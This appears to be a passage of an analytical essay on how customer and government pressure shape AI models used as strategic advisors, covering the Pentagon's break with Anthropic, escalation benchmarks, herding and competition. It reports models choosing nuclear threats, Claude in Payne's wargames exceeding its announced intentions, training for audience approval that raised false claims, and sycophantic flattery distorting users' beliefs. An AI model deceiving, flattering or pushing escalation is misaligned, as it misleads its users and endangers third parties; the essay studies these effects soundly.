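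The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many systems, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Palantir's technology chief then said the change had not affected operations. He was not a neutral judge, because Palantir had done much of the replacing.

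Seven months is quick for the Pentagon, because any replacement has to pass strict security reviews before it reaches a classified system. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system takes many months.

### What the case shows about restraint

Both of Anthropic's limits count as restraint, since one requires a human to make the decision to kill and the other protects people who aren't the client. But limiting how a model is used is different from making its advice cautious. Hegseth complained about what Claude might refuse to do, and a model that refuses to operate a drone autonomously can still give very hawkish advice about where to send one.

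The Pentagon may not have rejected the limits themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. About an hour later a State Department official, Jeremy Lewin, said that the contract rested on "all lawful use", terms that xAI had also accepted. If both were right, the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's principles as long as the law, not the vendor, set the boundary. If so, the case is only weak evidence that a government will drop an advisor for recommending restraint, though it is good evidence that a government will drop a vendor that claims a veto.

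The punishment also went far beyond what a dissatisfied company would have done, which is cancel the contract and sign with someone else. Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military. Days earlier, he had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which would be at least ten times what the contract was worth.

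In its petition, Anthropic argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

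### Could refusing pay for itself?

Customers who approve of a refusal might make up for the lost contract. At $20 a month, replacing $200 million would take about 830,000 extra subscribers who each stay for a year, which is plausible for a product with a worldwide audience. Replacing $2 billion would take more than eight million, which is much harder, so the punishment for refusing matters more to this calculation than the lost contract.

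It is hard to tell how many customers Anthropic won by refusing, because it also released three new versions of Opus between February and May, and any of them could have brought in customers who had never heard of the dispute. Downloads may also jump after a well-publicised stand even if few of the new users are still paying a year later. Some business customers also had a reason to leave, since any company with military work had to worry about Hegseth's order. Lin's March injunction eased fears that Anthropic would lose customers outside defence.

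A Pentagon official who still had a personal Claude subscription told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with it at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official's reason was practical, since GenAI.mil didn't allow the official to build agents or connect a model to an inbox.

### Do some models escalate more readily?

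To choose a more hawkish advisor, a government would need to know how AI models differ in this respect. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI have twice tested how hawkish different models are.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) first tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios, 100 each on military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Substituting different countries produced 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, added DeepSeek V3, which was also among the more escalatory models. All eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain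 and France than to China and Russia, according to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*.

The second test, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. Eight newer models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised one of nine nuclear-armed states and chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option in anywhere from 8 per cent of answers, for Baidu's ERNIE, to 23 per cent, for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers.

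Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation. But a government would find it hard to choose a model by these differences, because many of the answers were unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of them (42 per cent for DeepSeek), it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who wanted a nuclear threat on the list of options could often get one by asking the same model again.

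The share of nuclear options also varied with the client. Across all models, it was 31 per cent when the client was North Korea and 10 per cent when it was the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and suggesting a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's share by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2, but made no significant difference to most of the others.

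A model's hawkishness also depends on the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use nuclear weapons and was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. An undated commentary, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, describes a study in which DeepSeek and Qwen were the most likely to advise states to seek nuclear weapons. In the August 2026 benchmark, however, no two models differed significantly on that question, and nearly every answer was against seeking them.

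### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The benchmarks test single decisions and don't show what happens next. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play out whole crises against each other. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention, which they didn't have to honour, and then acted at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a move with a more violent one to represent an accident.

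The scenario set no deadline in nine games and set one in 12. The last two columns below leave out games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
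| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and followed through. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost every time. This is some of the most direct evidence so far that restraint loses contests. Claude, by contrast, kept its word when the stakes were low but repeatedly went further than it had announced once a crisis turned nuclear.

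In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 always used nuclear weapons and usually won. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it had not carried out an earlier threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. A contestant that is about to lose has little reason to avoid a gamble, and the same is true of trailing companies and losing wartime leaders.

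The numbers are so small that a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.2's two records would turn up about 6 per cent of the time even if deadlines made no difference. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. "Winning" here means a knockout or a better final position, often after nuclear weapons have gone off, and few governments would be grateful to an advisor for that kind of victory.

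Pressing harder rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves, and after 18 per cent once weapons were in use. The moves were mostly strategic complements, in the sense used earlier for firms. No model made even a minimal concession in the tournament, although eight of the 30 options were concessions. If models advise as they played, perhaps none of these three would advise a losing government to settle.

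Claude therefore looks like the hawk in Payne's games but like one of the doves in the nuclear benchmark. The two tests used different versions of Claude, and the games had it play a leader over many turns, while the benchmark had it answer a single multiple-choice question. A purchasing official who saw only one set of results could easily choose the wrong model.

### Has a government chosen a hawk?

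No public evidence suggests that any government has chosen a model because it recommends escalation. The closest case is the Pentagon, which gave other reasons for switching models. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He also said it was a mistake to have relied on a single model when the leading model changes every month. These are ordinary commercial reasons, though Michael had an interest in making the switch sound like an improvement.

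The timing also counts against the idea that the Pentagon prefers hawkish models. Payne's paper, in which Claude was the model that won by escalating, came out on 17 February, ten days before Trump's order, and the Pentagon still dropped Claude.

Escalation tests don't seem to be a routine part of government purchasing. CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* urges the American government to add them to its assessments of AI, which suggests that officials don't already rely on them. There could be classified evaluations that outsiders don't know about.

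### How states differ from other buyers

Because there are so few government buyers, government selection among AI advisors happens in large, infrequent jumps that depend on who holds office. The Pentagon's use of Claude went from widespread to nothing in seven months because two people gave orders. Losing one customer matters far less to a vendor with a thousand business customers. A court or the next administration could reverse those orders. Lin pointed out that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model after the blacklisting, so officials evidently still wanted the technology.

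Wars are too rare for a state to learn which advisor gives better advice about them, and states hardly ever cease to exist the way failed companies do. Courts often can't hold a state liable for the damage it does abroad, so it has less reason than a company to worry about an advisor whose advice harms foreigners. The results of advice therefore do little to push states toward either aggressive or cautious advisors, and other criteria can matter more in the choice.

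Secrecy weakens the pressure further. Companies can copy a successful competitor's instructions, but rival governments would struggle to learn what Maven recommended in Iran, or whether the recommendations were any good. The vendor may not know either. Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into the models it had supplied for national-security systems, so it would have to rely on the Pentagon to learn how they had performed.

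Political loyalty is the criterion that ordinary companies use least. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth said he would not let Big Tech's "ideological whims" hold troops hostage. Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance". The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim, so judges disagree about how much politics influenced the decision. But a vendor that reads the officials' statements could reasonably conclude that criticising the government is bad for sales.

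Selection for loyalty doesn't automatically favour aggressive advice. A president who wants to end a war will be happy with a loyal advisor that recommends a ceasefire. The danger is that the advisor stops being a check on the leader, whatever the leader wants. The Pentagon's move to several vendors could help, because a commander can compare what different models recommend before ordering a strike. But a commander who has already made a decision also has more chances to find a model that supports it.

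## From customer demand to model behaviour, and how long it takes

When clients want more aggressive advice, they can switch to a vendor that offers it, or developers can retrain their models to provide it. Retraining can change the overall mix of advice much faster, because a single release can change the advice that thousands of clients get.

### When customers move

An advisor gains market share when its customer numbers grow faster than average. If $x_i$ is advisor $i$'s share, $g_i$ is the yearly growth rate of its customer numbers, and $\bar g$ is the average growth rate across the market, then

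$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(g_i-\bar g).$$

With two advisors, the speed depends only on the gap $s$ between their growth rates, which is the strength of selection. The faster-growing advisor goes from a 10 per cent share to 50 per cent in

$$t=\frac{\ln 9}{s}\approx\frac{2.2}{s}\ \text{years}.$$

That is 110 years if its growth advantage is 2 per cent a year, 22 years at 10 per cent, and 4.4 years at 50 per cent. Going from 50 to 90 per cent takes equally long in each case.

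Companies can change AI vendors faster than any of these rates. Ramp, an expense-management firm, tracks what more than 50,000 American businesses pay for. In the year to April 2026, the share paying for Anthropic's models quadrupled while OpenAI's share barely changed, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). The ratio of Anthropic's share to OpenAI's therefore roughly quadrupled, which corresponds to a growth advantage of about 140 per cent a year. In a survey of about 500 respondents, relayed in SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now?*, Claude went from 21 to 48 per cent of enterprises in twelve months and OpenAI's lead shrank from 41 points to 8, a growth advantage of about 93 per cent a year. At these two rates, a 10 per cent share would reach 50 per cent in 1.6 and 2.4 years respectively.

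The pace didn't last. In April, 34.4 per cent of businesses paid for Anthropic's models and 32.3 per cent for OpenAI's. In a later update, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the figures were 42.4 and 39.5 per cent, so the ratio between them was still about 1.07.

Much of Anthropic's growth also came from companies that added a vendor or bought AI for the first time. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor, and that 52 per cent of companies using either Anthropic or OpenAI used both. Combined with the April figures, this implies that about 23 per cent of all businesses paid for both and only 12 per cent for Anthropic alone. Ramp describes switching costs as low, but a16z found that they were rising and that many OpenAI customers had stayed on older models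 that worked well enough.

Strategic advice seems to have caused little of this movement. The survey firm behind SaaStr's figures attributes much of Claude's rise to coding assistants. Menlo Ventures, quoted by Willison, says some companies had earlier left GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the strongest model available. Vendor data therefore show how quickly customers move when they have a strong reason to, and bolder advice probably isn't one for most of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, the bolder of two otherwise identical models ended up with 505 customers and its rival with 495, a gap of 2 per cent. Even if the bold model gained another 2 per cent on its rival every year, it would need 110 years to go from a tenth of the market to half.

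So for general-purpose models, 2 per cent a year is the most realistic of the three rates, and even that may be too high. Ten or even 50 per cent is plausible for a specialised strategy tool, because its customers buy it for the advice.

The equation also assumes that the same vendor stays ahead. Models change so often that this year's bolder vendor may be the more cautious one next year. Suppose a coin toss decides each year which of two vendors gets a 10 per cent growth advantage. After 22 years, most of the gains and losses have cancelled out, and the typical net change equals about five years of steady advantage, enough to lift a 10 per cent share to about 15 per cent.

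### Training a model to win

Developers can act before customers switch products. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a developer trains a model to win over an audience. It used two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

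A model wrote two versions of a text for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o mini, playing an audience of 20 people with different biographies, chose between the versions and commented on both. El and Zou trained the model on the versions that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The trained model then competed against the untrained one on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the output for misconduct.

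The table gives the results for text feedback, which on average produced the larger gains. A win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False claims, before and after | Other misconduct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | Not measured |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | Not measured |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populism, 26.7% → 29.9% |
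| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populism, 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging harm, 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging harm, 1.0% → 1.4% |

The abstract makes this sound more dramatic. It reports 7.5 per cent more engagement on social media alongside 188.6 per cent more disinformation, which is the Qwen row above. That increase is real, but it is only from about 17 posts out of 1,024 to about 49. The abstract's other pairings are mismatched. It reports 6.3 per cent more sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from the simpler training method and the rise in deception from text feedback. It also reports a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populism, but the gain in votes comes from Llama and the increases in disinformation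 and populism from Qwen.

The deceptive-marketing figure is especially weak. GPT-4o checked Llama's pitches three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 from the untrained model and 28, 26 and 26 from the trained one. Nearly all of the 14 per cent rise comes from one unusually low count before training.

There were exceptions. After training, Llama made fewer false claims on social media, although its posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but hardly more persuasive. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by facts such as age and income instead of biographies. Populism and misleading sales claims still rose, but on average, false claims about elections did not change and encouragement of harm fell slightly.

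El and Zou also asked real people which product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and the participants chose the trained Llama's version 520 times out of 925. The added persuasiveness therefore carries over to humans, though the test doesn't show that false claims were the reason. Real shoppers could also return a phone case that was described as silicone but turned out to be plastic, which the simulated audience couldn't do.

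Training a model to win usually made it somewhat less honest, even though nobody asked it to lie. The effect was mostly small and concerned persuasion, where a false claim deceives shoppers or voters and benefits whoever uses the model. Clients who follow strategic advice bear the results themselves, which should make false claims less attractive, provided the results arrive before the clients rate the advice.

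### Ratings that come before the results

Developers have long trained chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how users rate conversations in which Claude might distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions, which the paper calls disempowerment potential. Some of these conversations resemble aggressive advice, with Claude applauding confrontational tactics as "devastating" or a "kill shot" and users citing its judgements to justify increasingly aggressive actions against neighbours, institutions and business opponents.

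Such cases are uncommon. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, reports that about one in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, in a sample of 1.5 million from one week in December 2025. The classifiers flagged disempowerment potential in about 1.2 per cent of conversations about business and finance, compared with 9.5 per cent of those about relationships and lifestyle.

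Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

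The drop in ratings after users acted is partly a result of the method, because the classifiers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. People who click the rating buttons may also differ from other users. Still, the problem isn't limited to this dataset. A chief executive can rate advice about a takeover within a minute, years before anyone knows whether the takeover was wise. Training a model on such ratings teaches it to give advice that sounds good to someone who is about to act.

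However, training doesn't necessarily pass these preferences on to the model. Developers often use the ratings to build a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best from increasingly large samples. Stronger selection didn't change the share of disempowering replies much, which suggests that the preference model neither reproduced users' apparent taste for such replies nor corrected for it.

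### Competition that protects the client

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, offer a more hopeful theory. They prove that a user can do nearly as well with several self-interested advisors as with one perfectly aligned advisor, provided that the user's interests are close to a weighted average of the advisors' interests. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull. In symbols, there must be weights $w_i \geq 0$, adding up to at most 1, and a constant $c$ such that

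$$u(a,y)\approx \sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c$$

for every action $a$ and every state of the world $y$, where $u$ is the user's payoff and $U_i$ is advisor $i$'s.

In their example, a doctor consults AI systems built by rival drug companies. Suppose each system scores drugs by their benefit to the patient but adds 4 points for its own company's drug.

| Prescription | Benefit to the patient | Value to company A's system | Value to company B's system | Average of the two systems |
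|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Drug B | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

The average is exactly 2 points above the patient's benefit in both rows, so the biases cancel and the condition holds. Suppose both systems recommend drug A, and the doctor will keep whichever system proves more useful. Since the doctor's interests are an average of the two companies' interests, any change that helps the doctor must also help at least one company. Here, switching to drug B helps company B, which can get the doctor to keep its system by recommending that drug.

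This fails if every advisor leans the same way. Suppose the patient would do best with no drug, which is worth 9 points to them. Both systems also score that option at 9, but their average score is highest for drug B, at 10. Changing the weights can't fix this, because neither company gains anything when the doctor prescribes nothing. Clients who would do best to hold back could have the same problem if every vendor's model favours action. The Forethought note found a shared weakness of this kind in three leading chatbots.

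The theorem is a good answer to the worry that advisors will betray their clients, but even when its condition holds, it doesn't address the harm that faithful advisors could do to everyone else. An advisor perfectly aligned with the mining company would recommend the leaky waste pond, so ideal competition among advisors would lead to the same recommendation.

The user also has to know how good the advisors are. In the version closest to a real market, the user works out the average payoff from each advisor and signs up with the best one. A company that makes four big decisions a year can't estimate those averages from its own results.

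*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how competition can fail when nobody checks sellers' claims. In its model, online shops describe their products to a customer's AI agent. If the agent keeps no record of which shops exaggerated, there is an equilibrium in which every shop claims a perfect match and the agent can only choose at random. If it does keep a record, the number of purchases needed to guarantee that the customer benefits from comparing shops rises in proportion to the number of shops.

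*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar market using Amazon reviews. A third of the shops used confident, one-sided descriptions without inventing facts, and they took 73 to 78 per cent of the top recommendations. When agents compared earlier claims with customers' later feedback, that figure fell to 36 to 41 per cent, close to those shops' share of the market. Keeping records works well for guitar strings and video games, which people buy often and can judge soon afterwards, but takeovers offer far fewer chances to learn who exaggerates.

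### Better models, worse choices

Better models can also leave customers with a poorer choice. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three vendors, which can be put in terms of advice. Suppose 60 per cent of clients ought to go ahead with a plan, 40 per cent ought to hold back, and the vendors can't tell which clients are which. A single model would be right most often if it told everyone to go ahead, but it would still be wrong 40 per cent of the time. With three vendors, one gains by recommending restraint, because it wins the 40 per cent who need that advice instead of a third of the market. If all clients can recognise the right advice for them, they all get it.

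Then the models improve enough to sort clients into two equally large groups, one in which 60 per cent should hold back and one in which 80 per cent should go ahead. A single model's error rate falls from 40 to 30 per cent. But in the second group, a vendor that recommends restraint would win only 20 per cent of clients, less than the third it gets by agreeing with its rivals. All three vendors therefore tell everyone in that group to go ahead, and those who should hold back, 10 per cent of all clients, can no longer find the right advice anywhere.

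In this model, advice that only a minority of clients want disappears from the market when their share is smaller than one divided by the number of vendors. With three vendors, advice to show restraint survives only if more than a third of clients want it, but with ten, a tenth is enough. Having few vendors therefore endangers unpopular advice, though less so if a single AI model can argue for either course when a client asks, as current models usually can.

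*Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) simulated models that learn only from the customers who choose them. Each model came to specialise in its own customers and got worse at serving everyone else. In several tests, customers got the most accurate predictions when an intermediate number of models competed, because with too many, each had little data to learn from. The tests used images and census records, but a strategy vendor could face a similar feedback loop. If its bold model attracts bold clients and it trains on their ratings, later versions may become bolder.

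### Selling the same software to rivals

A vendor may also want different things from its advice than its clients do. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) models a developer that sells pricing software to competing firms for a flat fee. In the model, high prices would make the software less attractive to buy, so the developer does not design it to raise everyone's prices, even though it knows the software may end up competing against itself.

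The price-setting firms from the earlier example show why. Without software, each charges 40 and earns 1,600. If software set both prices at 60, each would earn 2,400. But a firm that cancelled its subscription could charge 50, take customers from its rival and earn 2,500, so neither firm would pay for the software. The developer in Harrington's model keeps the average price the same and makes money by tracking demand, which the firms can't do for themselves. It raises prices when demand is strong and lowers them when demand is weak, in both cases by more than the firms would if they could track demand. This increases industry profits and leaves consumers worse off.

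In *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, Harrington and Ortner (2025) model pricing software that firms can overrule, as clients can overrule an AI advisor. The average price still doesn't rise, and the developer deters firms from overruling the software by threatening to withdraw the service. Harrington discloses past work for a defendant in litigation over such software. The paper also cites contrary evidence, including a study by Assad and colleagues that found signs of reduced competition among German petrol stations using pricing software.

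The same reasoning can favour aggressive advice in markets where firms choose how much to produce. There, a firm facing a hard-line rival earned 1,152 with a hard-line advisor and 1,024 with a neutral one. Since the firm can work out the neutral advice without help, it would pay up to 128 for the hard-line advisor. A vendor could profit by selling hard-line advisors to both firms, even though both would be better off if neither had one, because a firm that refused to buy would do even worse against a rival that had one. This requires each firm to know about its rival's advisor and expect the rival to follow it, which is rare in practice.

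### What developers weigh besides sales

Developers don't train models to do everything that customers reward. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on their election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its political content, though they found no comparable limits on sales or social media. Anthropic reports that sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, has declined across model generations. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, and users tended to approve of those conversations. If Anthropic's report is right, developers can train against a behaviour that many users like.

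Developers also have commercial reasons to train models not to agree with bad ideas. Coding accounted for a large part of Anthropic's recent gain in companies' AI spending, according to a16z, and programmers quickly notice when a model agrees with a bad idea. They also train models on written principles, which let developers decide how a model should behave without asking what users prefer.

A few companies make most of these decisions. Chief information officers in a16z's survey expected OpenAI to take 53 per cent of companies' spending on AI models in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 per cent each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. If one of the three resists pressure for more aggressive advice, a large part of the market keeps a restrained default, but if it gives in, its customers may get such advice without asking for it. Customers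 could still switch fairly easily, since 81 per cent of those executives were using or testing at least three families of models, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

Even slight pressure on training can add up quickly. Suppose each release moves a model's default advice a tenth of the remaining distance towards what customers reward. With four releases a year, the advice would get halfway there in about 20 months, whereas a bold vendor with a 10 per cent growth advantage would need 22 years to win half the market. Customers could delay the change by staying on older models, but only until the vendor retires them.

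## Whether reputation rewards caution, conformity or boldness

A vendor whose advice ruined its clients would presumably lose customers, and fear of losing them might keep vendors careful even when clients like bold advice. But clients mostly judge an advisor by comparing it with others. Agreeing with the others can then be the safest way for an advisor to protect its reputation, even if they are all recommending something reckless.

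### Being wrong together

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explained why managers who worry about their reputations might ignore what they know and copy each other's investments. The same reasoning applies to advisors. Suppose half of all advisors are good and half are bad, and nobody, including the advisors, knows which are which. A client asks two of them in turn whether a takeover will succeed. Beforehand, the odds are even. Good advisors all see the same evidence, which points the right way 80 per cent of the time. Bad ones are in effect tossing a coin. If both report honestly, the client can work out the chance that the second advisor is good.

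| | Second advisor turns out right | Second advisor turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong alone hurts an advisor's reputation much more than being wrong along with another advisor. In this example, two good advisors never disagree, so if two advisors disagree and the first proves right, the second is probably bad.

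Now suppose the second advisor's evidence contradicts the first's recommendation. The two opinions cancel out, leaving even odds on the takeover. If the second advisor disagrees with the first, its reputation ends at 53 or 13 per cent, an average of 33. If it copies the first, the average is 56. A client who realises that second advisors always copy will learn nothing from their agreement, so the second advisor's reputation will stay at 50 per cent, which is still higher than 33. Economists call such copying "herding" and the protection it offers "sharing the blame".

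The client pays for two opinions but gets only one opinion's worth of information. The earlier takeover, which could gain $100 million or lose $150 million, is worth doing only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. When the first advisor recommends the deal, that chance is 65 per cent and the expected gain is $12.5 million. An honest second opinion would either raise the chance to 74 per cent or lower it to 50 per cent, in which case the client would walk away. Being able to avoid the deal in that case would raise the expected gain to about $22 million.

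Herding doesn't favour caution as such. If the first advisor had opposed the takeover, the second would have opposed it too.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the original paper, showed that advisors may herd even if good ones don't share the same evidence. An advisor who expects one answer to prove right may give that answer regardless of its own evidence. But advisors who know their own ability have less reason to herd. In the example, an advisor with private reason to think its chance of being good is above two-thirds can risk contradicting the first advisor. Weaker advisors then sometimes disagree just to look equally confident. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* likewise implies that people with strong reputations herd less, and that herding is more likely when experts' information is highly correlated.

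### Standing out

Reputation can also reward exaggeration. In Prendergast and Stole (1996), *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, a manager wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager overreacts to new information, because a timid response would suggest they had learned little. Later they become too reluctant to change course, because a big change would imply that their earlier decisions were mistaken. Similarly, a vendor launching its first strategy model might want its advice to look distinctive, but after recommending expansion for three years, it might be slow to recommend a retreat.

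Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, found that the second expert will contradict the first if being the only good expert is valuable enough. The two-advisor example shows how valuable. Suppose the client forms a view before the outcome is known. If the advisors agree, there is a 40 per cent chance that both are good and a 20 per cent chance that only the second is. If they disagree, they can't both be good, but the chance that only the second is good rises to a third. Let being one of two good advisors be worth 1, and being the only one be worth $V$. Disagreeing pays if

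$$\frac{V}{3} > \frac{2}{5}+\frac{V}{5},$$

which means that $V$ must be above 3. That is plausible for a specialised strategy tool, because two good tools would compete on price and a single one could charge much more. It is less plausible for a general-purpose model that earns most of its money from programming and office work.

Clients also have reputations to protect. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* models decision makers who want to look competent, and finds that they contradict other people's recommendations too often and sometimes refuse free advice. In the model, advisors who care only about the outcome slant their recommendations to compensate. A chief executive who wants to look competent might likewise overrule an AI advisor's warning or its call to attack.

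### Analysts, fund managers and forecasters

Young professionals seem to face pressure to conform. *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) found, in data from 1992 to 1994, that younger managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after performing poorly. Younger managers also held more conventional portfolios and took less of the risk that makes a fund's results differ from the market's.

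Stock analysts show a similar pattern. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that, among equally accurate analysts, inexperienced ones were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Clement and Tse (2005) found that analysts become bolder with experience and after accurate forecasts. Lamont (2002) reported that economic forecasters also become more radical as they grow older and more established.

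Clement and Tse found that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than those that followed the herd, whereas Lamont found that radical economic forecasts were less accurate. This may be because an analyst's own research helps more in predicting a company's earnings than in predicting inflation or growth. A client therefore can't assume that an advisor who disagrees with the others is more accurate or less accurate than they are.

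Employers may also reward a particular slant, such as optimism, as well as accuracy and conformity. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, for analysts covering shares their own firm had helped to sell. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock-market mania of the time.

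An advisor can become famous for one spectacular success, even though that success may be evidence of poor judgement. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) reached this conclusion with a formal model and found support for it in two laboratory experiments and in economists' forecasts for the Wall Street Journal. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to what they see are more likely to predict extreme events.

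Suppose that the size of an event follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasters each get a clue equal to the true size plus an independent error, which also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The careful forecaster predicts half the clue, which is the best forecast, while the overreactor predicts the full clue. When an event larger than 2 occurs, the overreactor has predicted one about 64 per cent of the time and the careful forecaster about 6 per cent. But the overreactor's typical error is 1, compared with 0.71 for the careful forecaster, and more than four in five of its predictions of an event larger than 2 are false alarms.

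*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the most conventional forecasters of interest rates and inflation were the most accurate overall, but that people saw contrarians with one or two big successes as the real experts. A critic at Daily Speculations objected that the forecasts covered only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that the measure of accuracy was unfamiliar. The theoretical point doesn't depend on those data, though how often it applies in practice does.

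The evidence on analysts' careers suggests that AI vendors will conform at first and deviate more freely later. But vendors replace their models after a year or so, before a model can build up a record like an experienced analyst's. The company's reputation lasts longer, and a large vendor could probably survive one unusual recommendation that went wrong. Such a failure would hurt a little-known vendor more, though a well-publicised success would also help it more.

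### How alike AI models are

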